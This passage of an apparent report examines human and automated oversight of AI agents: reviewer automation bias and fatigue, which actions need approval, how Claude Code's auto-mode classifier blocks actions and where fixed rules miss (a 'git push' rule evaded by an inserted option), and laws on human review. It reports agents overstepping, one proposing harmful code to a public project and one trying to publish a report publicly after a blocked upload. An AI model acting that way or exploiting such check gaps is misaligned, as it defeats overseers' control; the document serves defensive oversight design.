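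Participants may have followed the generic model for reasons other than inattention. In the researchers' tests, the generic model predicted loan repayment more accurately than the fair model (91.7% against 84.5%), so a participant paid by results had a financial reason to accept its advice. In follow-up sessions with 13 participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation. Reviewers who see a problem may still approve the result if nobody has told them that the problem is a reason to refuse.

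Even an attentive reviewer would struggle to see this kind of bias in one pair of applicants or one shortlist. If the invoice agent recommended which suppliers to pay first and regularly put the smallest ones last, each week's list could look sensible. A reviewer would notice the pattern only by comparing the lists over several months.

### Where reviewers improved the result

In the programming study, participants fixed some of the agent's silent defects much more often than others. Nine of 12 participants fixed code that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 fixed a scheduling program that merged back-to-back classes as if they overlapped. Participants spent longer on the scheduling task, an average of 8.7 minutes compared with 6.1 on the refund task, so effort doesn't explain the difference.

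A more plausible explanation is that most people already know what a refund should do to a balance, so they can predict the right answer before they look at the agent's. The scheduling error appears only when one class starts the same minute another ends, and a reviewer has to think of that case before testing it. Dissanayake and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their pilot had given no sign that the tasks would differ so much.

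Knowledge of the subject also helped. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven members, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the trend is as expected. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. For the invoice company, this suggests that a bookkeeper who has never used an agent may review payments better than a frequent agent user with no bookkeeping experience.

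A recent failure may also make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so this result is tentative and needs a larger study.

In the tasks where reviewers did well, they could compare the agent's work with something the agent had not supplied, such as a refund rule. The analysts and recruiters usually had only the agent's recommendation and their own first impression, and they often saw the recommendation before forming that impression.

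Outside information also helped in a real case in July 2026, when an agent that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing proposed harmful code to a public software project. A human maintainer refused to approve the code, according to an AISI statement quoted in Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that a student had warned the maintainer about it.

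## Deciding which actions need a person

Reviewers can pay more attention to harmful requests when they see fewer harmless ones, so an organisation has to choose which actions need approval. If it doesn't, users tend to decide for themselves. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point skipped permission prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that let an agent do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

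### Four questions about each action

The first step is to list everything the agent can do, in more detail than the names of its tools. The invoice agent may use the same payment tool to pay a long-standing supplier the agreed amount and to pay a stranger ten times as much, and these two actions need different treatment. Four questions are enough to decide whether most actions on the list need a person.

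Whether an action needs a person's approval depends partly on whether the company can undo it before it does harm. A clerk can retype an old account number in seconds, but that doesn't bring back money the company has already sent to the new one. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls appeared to be irreversible on their own, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is rough, because a model classified each call separately and almost half the calls came from software engineering. An accounts department makes more payments than a programmer does, so its share of irreversible actions will be higher.

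Whether an action needs a person's approval depends partly on how much harm it could do. An email reminder sent to the wrong supplier can't be undone, but it usually requires no more than an apology. A large payment to the wrong account could leave the company unable to pay its staff.

Some actions don't need anyone's judgement because a fixed rule can decide them. For example, software compares an invoice total with a purchase order more reliably than a tired clerk. But a person needs to judge whether a supplier's reason for charging more is believable, because no rule can decide that.

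The last question is whether a reviewer could see the fault. If not, the company has to give the reviewer a way to find out, such as phoning the supplier on a known number, or stop relying on the review. For example, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that non-technical users of Cowork, its agent for general office work, shouldn't be expected to judge shell commands. Cowork therefore runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only the folders the user selects.

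The answers point to one of four ways to handle an action. Software should block actions that could do serious harm and that the agent has no good reason to take. An automated check suits actions that a rule or a second model can judge well. A person should decide when an action could do great harm, no rule can determine whether to allow it, and the reviewer is able to spot what is wrong with it. The remaining actions can run without approval, as long as someone checks the results early enough to undo a mistake.

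For the invoice agent, the list might look like this:

| Action | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice or look up an order | Let run, inspect later | It changes nothing |
| Match an invoice to an order | Let run, inspect later | A clerk can undo a bad match before payment |
| Pay the ordered amount into an account the company has paid before | Automated check | A rule can compare the amount, order and account |
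| Pay more than the order allows | Ask a person | Someone has to judge the supplier's explanation |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Ask a person, who phones the supplier | The change redirects every later payment |
| Pay into a new account that nobody has confirmed | Forbid | The company may not get the money back, and the payment can wait |
| Raise the agent's own payment limit | Forbid | No invoice requires it |
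| Stop buying from a supplier | Ask a person | A manager should answer for the choice |

The ban on paying into unconfirmed accounts deals with the fraud that a finance director could not have spotted from the payment alone. Software can check whether anyone phoned the supplier to confirm the account.

Sensible people will still disagree about whether some actions need approval. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had language models imitate three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label 125 coding-agent actions. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. The reviewers were simulated, but a company should expect similar disagreements among real ones and decide who settles them.

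### When a review is worth its cost

A rough calculation helps with borderline actions. Asking a person is worthwhile if

p × c × L > k + (1 − p) × f × D

In this inequality, p is the chance that the action is harmful, c the catch rate, L the loss if a harmful action goes through, k the cost of a review, f the false rejection rate and D the cost of delaying an acceptable action. The left side is the average loss that each review prevents. The right side is the average total cost of each review, including delays from false rejections.

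With invented inputs, two of the invoice agent's actions fall on opposite sides of the line:

| | Change of bank details | Invoice match |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of harm (p) | 0.5% | 1% |
| Catch rate (c) | 60% | 50% |
| Loss (L) | £40,000 | £20 |
| Cost of review (k) | £10 | £1 |
| False rejection rate (f) | 5% | 3% |
| Cost of delay (D) | £50 | £2 |
| **Average loss prevented** | **£120.00** | **£0.10** |
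| **Average cost of asking** | **£12.49** | **£1.06** |

The bank change is worth reviewing even though it is less likely to be wrong than the match. But this depends on the catch rate, which here assumes that the reviewer phones the supplier. At the 5% catch rate of Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts, the review would prevent only £10 of loss, less than it costs.

A review can also pass this test but leave too much risk. The average loss per bank change is £200 without review and £80 with the phone call. A reflexive click on "approve" costs almost nothing, so it might pass the test too, but at a 5% catch rate the average loss would still be £190. If the company cannot accept the remaining loss, it has to improve the review or forbid the action. Averages are a particularly poor guide to losses the company couldn't survive, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing £10 million has the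 same average loss as a certain bill for £10,000.

If an automated check runs first, p and c have to describe only the actions that get past it. Harmful actions should be rarer among those, but they may also be harder to recognise, as they were for Anthropic's testers.

### A reviewer who tires

The cost test treats each action separately, but the catch rate for one action can depend on how many others the reviewer has to answer. Turan simulated this with the same 125 actions. Simple rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and every action at or above a chosen threshold went to a simulated reviewer. That reviewer's reliability, r, was

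r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − capacity))

Load is the number of actions the reviewer has already judged, and capacity is the number they can judge before tiring. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action until their load passes 25. After that, each review lowers their chance of catching one by two percentage points, so it is 80% at a load of 35 and reaches its floor of 20% at a load of 65.

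| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending more actions to the reviewer brings in dangerous ones that would otherwise run without review, but it also adds safe ones, which tire the reviewer before the next dangerous action arrives. Past a certain point, the harm from this fatigue exceeds the benefit of reviewing more actions.

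Without accounting for reviewer fatigue, Turan reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Turan treated letting through an action from the most dangerous group as 50 times as bad as an unnecessary review, and under that weighting the best policy was to send almost everything to a person.

This is a simulation, and its result follows largely from a decline in reliability that Turan assumed instead of measuring in people. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, unlike real reviewers. Even when exhausted, it catches 20% of dangerous actions, more than the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers averaged.

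The 64% is not a target either, because Turan deliberately chose difficult cases and labelled 83 of the 125 as needing approval or a block. In ordinary work, where nearly every action is harmless, the best share to send is probably much smaller. If the invoice company asked the clerk about every match, it could cost more than the £1.06 in the table, because the clerk might also become less careful with the next change of bank details.

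Turan doesn't recommend this approach for problems such as banking fraud, where an organisation eventually learns which decisions were right. It can then measure how often people and software are right and use whichever does better. Many of the invoice agent's mistakes are also discovered eventually, so the company should replace its guesses with measurements once it has them.

### How Claude Code's automated check decides

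Claude Code's auto mode combines all four treatments. According to Anthropic's documentation, rules from the user or the organisation normally come first and can block an action, force an approval prompt or let the action run. Claude Code then allows most file reading and most edits inside the project folder, which a programmer can inspect later. A second model, the classifier, checks nearly all other actions.

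The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons more carefully about the actions the first flags. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the first stage alone missed 6.6% of real actions that went beyond a user's instructions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second stage raised the share of missed actions to 17% but cut wrongful blocks to 0.4%. Anthropic accepted the additional misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

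In these tests, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic left out the explanations so that a plausible excuse couldn't influence the decision.

By default, the check blocks changes to production systems, the live systems that customers or staff depend on. It also stops the agent from mass-deleting data in cloud storage, permanently destroying files that existed before the session, granting access permissions or merging code that no human has approved. A user can clear many of these blocks by naming the exact action. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, telling the agent to "force-push this branch" authorises it to overwrite a project's shared history, but asking it to "clean up the repo" doesn't.

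The classifier should never approve certain other actions, even at the user's request. The built-in example is sending private code or secrets to an outside destination, and organisations can add their own rules. To take such an action, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic describes an internal case in which an agent failed to upload a report to a company drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the check blocked the attempt.

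A never-approve rule still depends on how a model interprets it. For actions that must never run, Anthropic advises organisations to put a fixed rule in centrally managed settings, which blocks the action before the classifier considers it. Fixed rules can also miss cases. For example, a rule that requires approval for commands beginning with "git push", which uploads code, misses the same command if an option comes between "git" and "push". Giving the invoice agent no tool for changing its payment limit would be safer than writing a rule about how it might phrase the request.

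When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can look for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system returns to manual approval, but only until the user approves an action. Users can't change these thresholds. In an unattended run, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working. A company that counts this fallback as human review therefore needs to make sure someone is there to respond.

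### What a check cannot replace

Anthropic defends auto mode by arguing that its check catches far more than people do when they click through prompts. Some critics accept this comparison but want a different kind of protection. In March, the software developer Willison (2026) objected in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that AI-based protections are unpredictable by nature. He wanted coding agents to run by default in a sandbox, which sets fixed limits on the files and network connections they can use.

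After Anthropic published its results in August, Willison agreed that auto mode was better than constantly asking people for approval. But its check would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and Willison preferred to deny agents access to harmful tools and sensitive data.

Anthropic largely agrees about the limits of its check. Its guide to sandboxes calls the classifier "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary" and recommends isolation as an extra layer for unattended runs, though auto mode does not require it. Isolation can also reduce the reviewer's workload. Anthropic reports that a sandbox that let Claude Code work largely without interruption cut permission prompts by 84%.

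But isolation doesn't show whether an agent is using its permitted access well. An invoice agent with no access to the bank can't send money to a thief, but it can't pay suppliers either. The company could let the agent prepare payments and have a separate system release them, but a person or an automated check would still have to decide which ones to release. It makes sense to start with isolation, because it limits the damage however often later checks fail, and then to check what the agent can still do.

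Another objection is that some decisions need a person even if software would catch more errors. If the company stops buying from a supplier, the supplier can reasonably expect a manager to have made that decision and to answer for it. The manager's approval is needed for legitimacy, so it may be worth requiring even if managers catch few errors. Some laws also require a human decision. Similarly, Claude Code's classifier cannot give the approval an organisation requires for a connected service, or the consent a tool requires from the user. The argument from legitimacy is much weaker if the manager approves the agent's choice without considering it, because then the manager hasn't really made the decision.

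Anthropic also advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Someone making a few important changes might be more careful than Anthropic's own testers, who did badly. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every action, but it gives no catch rate for them, so its advice rests on judgement. For the most serious changes, it is safest to let either the check or a careful reviewer stop the action.

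### Watching and interrupting

A person can let the agent work and interrupt it when something goes wrong, instead of approving each action. Anthropic found signs that Claude Code users move towards this approach as they gain experience. Full automatic approval becomes about twice as common, reaching more than 40% of sessions among people who have had 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

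Anthropic takes this as evidence that experienced users still supervise their agents. It says regulators should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively, and it argues against rules that require approval of every action.

The interruption rate doesn't show how carefully people were watching. When Anthropic sampled 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason (32%) was to provide missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic points out that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. It doesn't report how many harmful actions the interruptions prevented.

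Interviews suggest that developers rarely watch their agents closely. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) spoke to 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers supervised agents by setting limits beforehand, planning the work with the agent, monitoring it in real time and reviewing the result. They rarely monitored in real time, and most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning. Some noticed problems only from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run.

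Intervening was also difficult. One developer said that giving an agent new context partway through didn't get it back on track, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

These findings could be consistent with Anthropic's, since a user can interrupt one turn in 11 without watching the other ten closely. The interviews also have limits. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers mostly gave agents small, quick tasks, which Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest may explain why they saw little need to watch. People supervising hours-long runs might pay more attention, or they might lose concentration, as Bainbridge expected of plant operators.

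Accounting may be harder to supervise than programming. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, and Anthropic cautions that its findings may not carry over to fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Even in programming, it says, noticing when an agent is going wrong takes technical knowledge and constant attention, and is harder when several agents work at once.

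Watching the agent could still help with invoice matching, because a clerk who notices several bad matches can stop the agent and correct them before the company pays anyone. But a payment may leave within a second of the agent's request, too quickly for anyone to interrupt, so the company needs to decide beforehand whether to allow it.

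## What general law requires of a human reviewer

Some laws require a person to make or check a decision regardless of cost, so a review that fails the cost test may still be compulsory. Particular professions and industries have additional rules. The laws that apply across sectors mostly protect individuals, so they cover little of the invoice agent's work. Paying a limited company the amount on its purchase order is not a decision about a person. Dropping a self-employed supplier who depends on the contract for a living might be, and shortlisting job applicants or scoring borrowers certainly is.

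### Oversight of high-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. Some of these are part of a product that EU safety law already covers. Others stand alone and serve listed purposes in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that using a system in one of these fields doesn't by itself make it high-risk. Paying suppliers isn't among the listed purposes.

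The Act splits the work between the provider, which makes the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider's duties are in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the Act's text. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. It must also supply the system in a form that enables those people, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

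- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it works abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe stop

The provider can build some measures, such as a stop button, into the product and specify others for the deployer to carry out.

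The Act's only requirement on automation bias is that reviewers can stay aware of it, and awareness may not achieve much. The explicit warning in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not stop people from following a discriminatory model. A provider could put a similar warning in its manual without changing how people review.

But Article 14 also says that people must be able to oversee the system "effectively", and a regulator could reasonably want evidence of that. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how such testing might develop, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. The choice matters because a product with a clear override button and a training video would pass most checklists, even if its reviewers caught only one error in seven.

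The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to "natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. An automated check can help these people but can't replace them. Deployers are otherwise free to organise their own staff, so the Act sets no number of reviewers and no minimum time per case.

Other parts of Article 26 create work for a reviewer. A deployer with reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed, must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Somebody therefore needs the power to switch the system off as well as to reject individual recommendations. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, which can help them find a bias that shows only across many decisions.

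### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces on a street camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

This is the only place where either article sets a number of reviewers. The Act's preamble allows one of the two to be the person operating the system, so the rule is weaker than a full separation of duties, under which the person who requests an action may not approve it. A second person also doesn't double the protection, because two people who compare the same blurred image with the same photograph may well make the same mistake, just as people and software overlooked some of the same commands in Anthropic's study.

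The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This is a large exception because police and border forces are among the most likely users. Article 26 still bars the police from making a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the output of a system that identifies people after the event, such as from recorded footage.

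### The new dates

Neither article binds anyone yet. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

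The amendments change who has to follow Articles 14 and 26, but not the wording of the articles. The Commission can limit Article 14 for products whose own safety law gives equivalent protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify where it will do so. The amendments also remove machinery from the direct scope of both articles, and the Commission has to write comparable requirements for AI into the machinery rules instead.

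The Act's high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, a system counts as already on the market if one unit of the same type and model was lawfully on the market by that date. An employer that buys an established recruitment tool might therefore never come under Article 26, as long as the tool's design does not change significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

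Article 4 of the EU AI Act already applies to ordinary systems as well as high-risk ones, so it would cover an invoice agent in the EU. It used to require organisations to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among staff who use AI. Now they must take measures to support AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lewis Silkin notes that Article 26 still sets more specific competence and training requirements for high-risk systems. A general course on AI might therefore be enough for the invoice clerk but not for someone who oversees a hiring tool.

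### When a score is already the decision

The postponement doesn't affect the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

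The EU's Court of Justice treated Article 22 as a prohibition in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. An organisation can therefore break it even if nobody complains. There are three exceptions: the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

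A human reviewer can therefore have two different roles under the law. If a person is meaningfully involved before a decision is made, the decision is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. If an exception allows a solely automated decision, a person may have to reconsider it afterwards, so a company that chooses full automation still needs someone who can do that.

In SCHUFA, a bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative report from the credit agency. She asked the agency what data it held about her. It told her her score and the general method for calculating it, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it made no decisions itself, because its customers decided whether to enter into contracts.

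The court rejected that argument. It held that producing the score is itself the decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court handling the case had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would owe no explanation, and the bank could not give one because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

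The judgment did not examine what any loan officer did, but its reasoning suggests that a token review would probably not be enough. If a low score nearly always leads to a refusal, the score still determines the result even when an officer signs every refusal. The same problem could arise if the invoice company bought risk scores from an outside firm and a manager routinely dropped every self-employed supplier with a low score.

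The court did not say how often the manager would have to disagree with the score. A figure might not help, because even a careful reviewer would agree with a very accurate score nearly every time. It would be more useful to know whether the manager looked at anything besides the score and whether that could have changed the result.

### Uber's risk team

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had considered that kind of evidence eight months earlier. Four drivers who had lost their Uber accounts over alleged fraud argued that software had made the decisions. *Uber judgment*, an account of the ruling by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports Uber's defence that software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two members of a risk team then made the final decision. Uber said its internal protocols required them to analyse other facts and circumstances before confirming or ruling out fraud.

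The court found that the decisions about three of the four drivers were solely automated, even though Uber's review step was better on paper than those at many companies. It had two reviewers and a written instruction to look beyond the software's output. But Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them respond.

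Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023), a statement by the group that brought the case, quotes the court's finding that the review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The risk team worked in Kraków, and Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the team had. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver before deciding whether to make a temporary block permanent.

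The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber had held a personal interview with that driver before closing the account, and the court accepted this as plausible evidence that a person had really intervened. The interview could also have given the reviewers information that the software lacked.

An interview with the driver is still only symbolic, like clicking a button, if the reviewer can't change the outcome. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the ruling, summarises EU guidelines on Article 22, which require the person who intervenes to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

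The case also shows that a log of approvals would prove little. Uber could name the team and describe its protocol, but that was not enough. A company in the same position would probably do better to produce reviewers' training records, logs of the evidence they opened in each case, and cases in which they overruled the software.

Under the Amsterdam court's reading of the GDPR, a company that adds a competent reviewer may owe the person affected less explanation. The court held that the right to information about the logic of an automated decision covers only solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises this reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person decides, and prefers the broader view of Austria's data protection authority.

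### No reviewer at all

Uber's other dispute concerns decisions that, according to the regulator, no person reviewed. OECD's *Uber Fined €825 Million for Automated Driver Account Suspensions Without Due Process* (2026) records that the Dutch data protection authority fined the company in August 2026 for breaking the same rule. The fine covers temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings, according to *Automated decisions*, a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case.

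Uber disputes the decision and says it will appeal. In news coverage republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Uber says that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it did not close such accounts permanently without human review. The events date from 2018 to 2022. If the decision survives the appeal, a company won't be able to assume that a temporary automatic block is harmless, since a driver who can't work for a week loses a week's income.

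Small decisions may also have a considerable effect together. In a related ruling on the same day, the Amsterdam court found that Uber's pricing system as a whole affected drivers considerably, because it applied to every passenger and so determined the drivers' income. In a collective claim published by Rechtspraak, the Dutch courts' website, the claimants now argue that setting pay and allocating rides automatically breaks Article 22. If the claim succeeds, adding an approval step would not be a practical remedy, because a person could hardly approve every fare.

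### Protection for reviewers of platform work

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers companies that organise work through an app. Under Article 10, a platform must employ enough people to oversee its automated decisions, and they must have the competence, training and authority to do so, including the authority to override those decisions. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, so platforms can't use the GDPR's exceptions to automate these decisions.

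The directive also bars platforms from dismissing, disciplining or otherwise mistreating reviewers for doing this work. This protection could matter more than another hour of training. An employee who restores a suspended account may be blamed if the driver turns out to be a fraudster, but few managers will hear about an honest driver who stays suspended.

Workers can ask a contact person with the necessary competence and authority for an explanation, and can request a review of certain decisions. The platform normally has two weeks to answer a review request. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The directive binds private companies only through those national laws, so a platform must check the rules in each country where it operates.

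### California, the UK and Colorado

California has one of the clearest definitions of human involvement. Its privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making, which received final approval in September 2025, cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. They apply when a business uses technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

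All three conditions have to hold. Uber's team would have had trouble showing that it analysed other information, and so would a loan officer who sees only a score. But a reviewer can meet the conditions and still contribute little. The analysts in Anthropic's randomised trial had the data and were free to choose, but they mostly followed the agent.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22, and the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires organisations to consider how far profiling determined the decision and allows ministers to make regulations on what counts.

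Falling short also has milder consequences than in the EU. A British company can generally automate a significant decision if it informs the person, lets them respond and contest the decision, and provides human intervention on request. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records. If the invoice company let its agent drop a self-employed supplier, it might not need a manager to approve the decision first, but it would need someone who could reconsider it.

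Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have let people appeal harmful automated decisions, with human review where technically feasible. Lawmakers postponed it to 30 June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law is narrower, starts on 1 January 2027 and keeps a form of human review after an adverse decision. A company with customers or applicants in Colorado should check the final text and any implementing rules before it appoints reviewers.

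### What the laws leave undefined

None of these laws fully defines "authority". Article 26 of the AI Act requires it but doesn't specify what the reviewer must have authority to do. Article 14 suggests an answer by referring to overriding an output and stopping the system, but these are separate powers. A recruiter might be allowed to reject one recommendation but not to suspend the tool for the whole company. The Commission must now write guidelines on Article 26 as well as Article 14, which may help.

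The Platform Work Directive and California's rules are more specific, because both require that the reviewer have the power to change a decision. But they don't specify whether a manager can reverse the reviewer's choice, or what reasons justify an override. If every override goes to a manager who usually reinstates the software's decision, a reviewer with an override button still has no useful authority to override. Some participants in the Joint Research Centre's follow-up sessions wanted guidance on when to overrule a recommendation, but none of these laws provides enough detail for a particular job.

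The organisation has to fill these gaps itself. The invoice company has to decide whether a purchasing manager may keep a supplier the agent recommends dropping, on what grounds, and whether the finance director can reverse that decision.

| Law | What the reviewer must know | What the reviewer must be able to decide | Protection of the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | The system's abilities and limits, how to interpret its output, and the risk of automation bias | Whether to disregard, override or reverse an output, or stop the system; "authority" not defined | "Necessary support", but no specific protection from dismissal |
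| GDPR, Article 22 | Enough to be competent to change the decision, according to EU guidelines | Whether to change the decision, according to the same guidelines | None specified |
| EU Platform Work Directive (through national law) | Enough to oversee and evaluate automated decisions, with training | Whether to override an automated decision | Protection from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment |
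| California's automated decision rules (compliance by January 2027) | How to interpret and use the output, and other relevant information | Whether to make or change the decision | None specified |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Not specified; involvement must be "meaningful" | Not specified | None specified |
| Colorado's replacement law (from January 2027) | Depends on the final text and implementing rules | Outcome of a review after an adverse decision | Depends on the final text and implementing rules |

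## Sector rules on who may approve

In some occupations, the law determines who may approve or refuse something. A doctor's right to refuse a treatment comes from a licence, and a brokerage supervisor's right to approve an advertisement comes from a registration. An administrator can make any account an "approver", but that doesn't give its owner a licence or registration. If an unlicensed clerk uses such an account to refuse a patient's treatment, the software will record the decision as valid, but the refusal may be unlawful even if a doctor would have decided the same way.

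### Refusing health care in California

US health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. In California, SB 1120 has governed this decision since January 2025. Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers* explains that software may help with the review, but only a licensed physician or other health care professional may determine medical necessity. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on that ground.

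The reviewer's licence also has to suit the case. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) refers to professionals competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues, so an eye doctor probably couldn't deny a request for heart surgery. California already required this before the bill, which adds that the reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

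The bill leaves unclear whether an insurer can automate its approvals. Its ban on software covers only decisions that go against the patient, but it also reserves every determination of medical necessity for a licensed professional, and an approval may count as one. An insurer that wants to approve requests automatically should settle this point with its regulator first.

California also limits how long an insurer may take to answer a request, with a limit of 72 hours for urgent ones, according to the copy of the law in ETO AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024). The law sets no minimum time that a reviewer must spend on a case.

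Other states have passed similar laws. Texas bars automated systems from making an adverse decision, even in part, and Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement. Maine lets therapists use AI for administrative work but not to make treatment decisions, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), so a therapist's approval wouldn't make an AI treatment decision lawful.

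### 1.2 seconds a case at Cigna

In March 2023 Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported in ProPublica that doctors at Cigna, a large US insurer, were rejecting claims without opening the patients' files. A program called PxDx picked out the claims, and doctors signed off on the denials in groups. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told the reporters. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case.

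At that pace a doctor would get through 3,000 cases an hour. A later ProPublica article, republished by the doctors' campaign group PNHP, describes Cigna dashboards from early 2022 that allowed four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. That is 200 times as long per case, but medical directors reportedly complained that it was still too short to do the job well.

The 1.2-second average could come from a doctor accepting a batch of 50 denials in one minute, so it doesn't mean that anyone read a file for 1.2 seconds.

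A Cigna spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* "categorically" disagreed with the report and described PxDx as a way to pay claims for routine, low-cost screenings faster. Cigna also said the system doesn't prevent patients from receiving care. A former executive found the explanation about faster payment unconvincing, telling ProPublica that Cigna had paid these claims before the system existed. Two members later sued Cigna, which responded that it uses technology to verify codes, according to The Hospitalist.

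If PxDx only compares the billing code for a test with a list of accepted diagnoses, a doctor may have little to read, but then the doctor's signature adds little and Cigna shouldn't count it as a medical review. If the reason for the denial is that the patient didn't need the test, SB 1120 would now require someone to consider that patient's history. Either way, licensed doctors signed off on the denials, so a law that only specified who must decide would not have prevented what ProPublica described.

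### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing whether a licensed person has to review each decision. Doctronic, a health technology company, offers an AI service that renews existing prescriptions for $4. State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*), but Utah can temporarily waive some state rules to let a company test a product.

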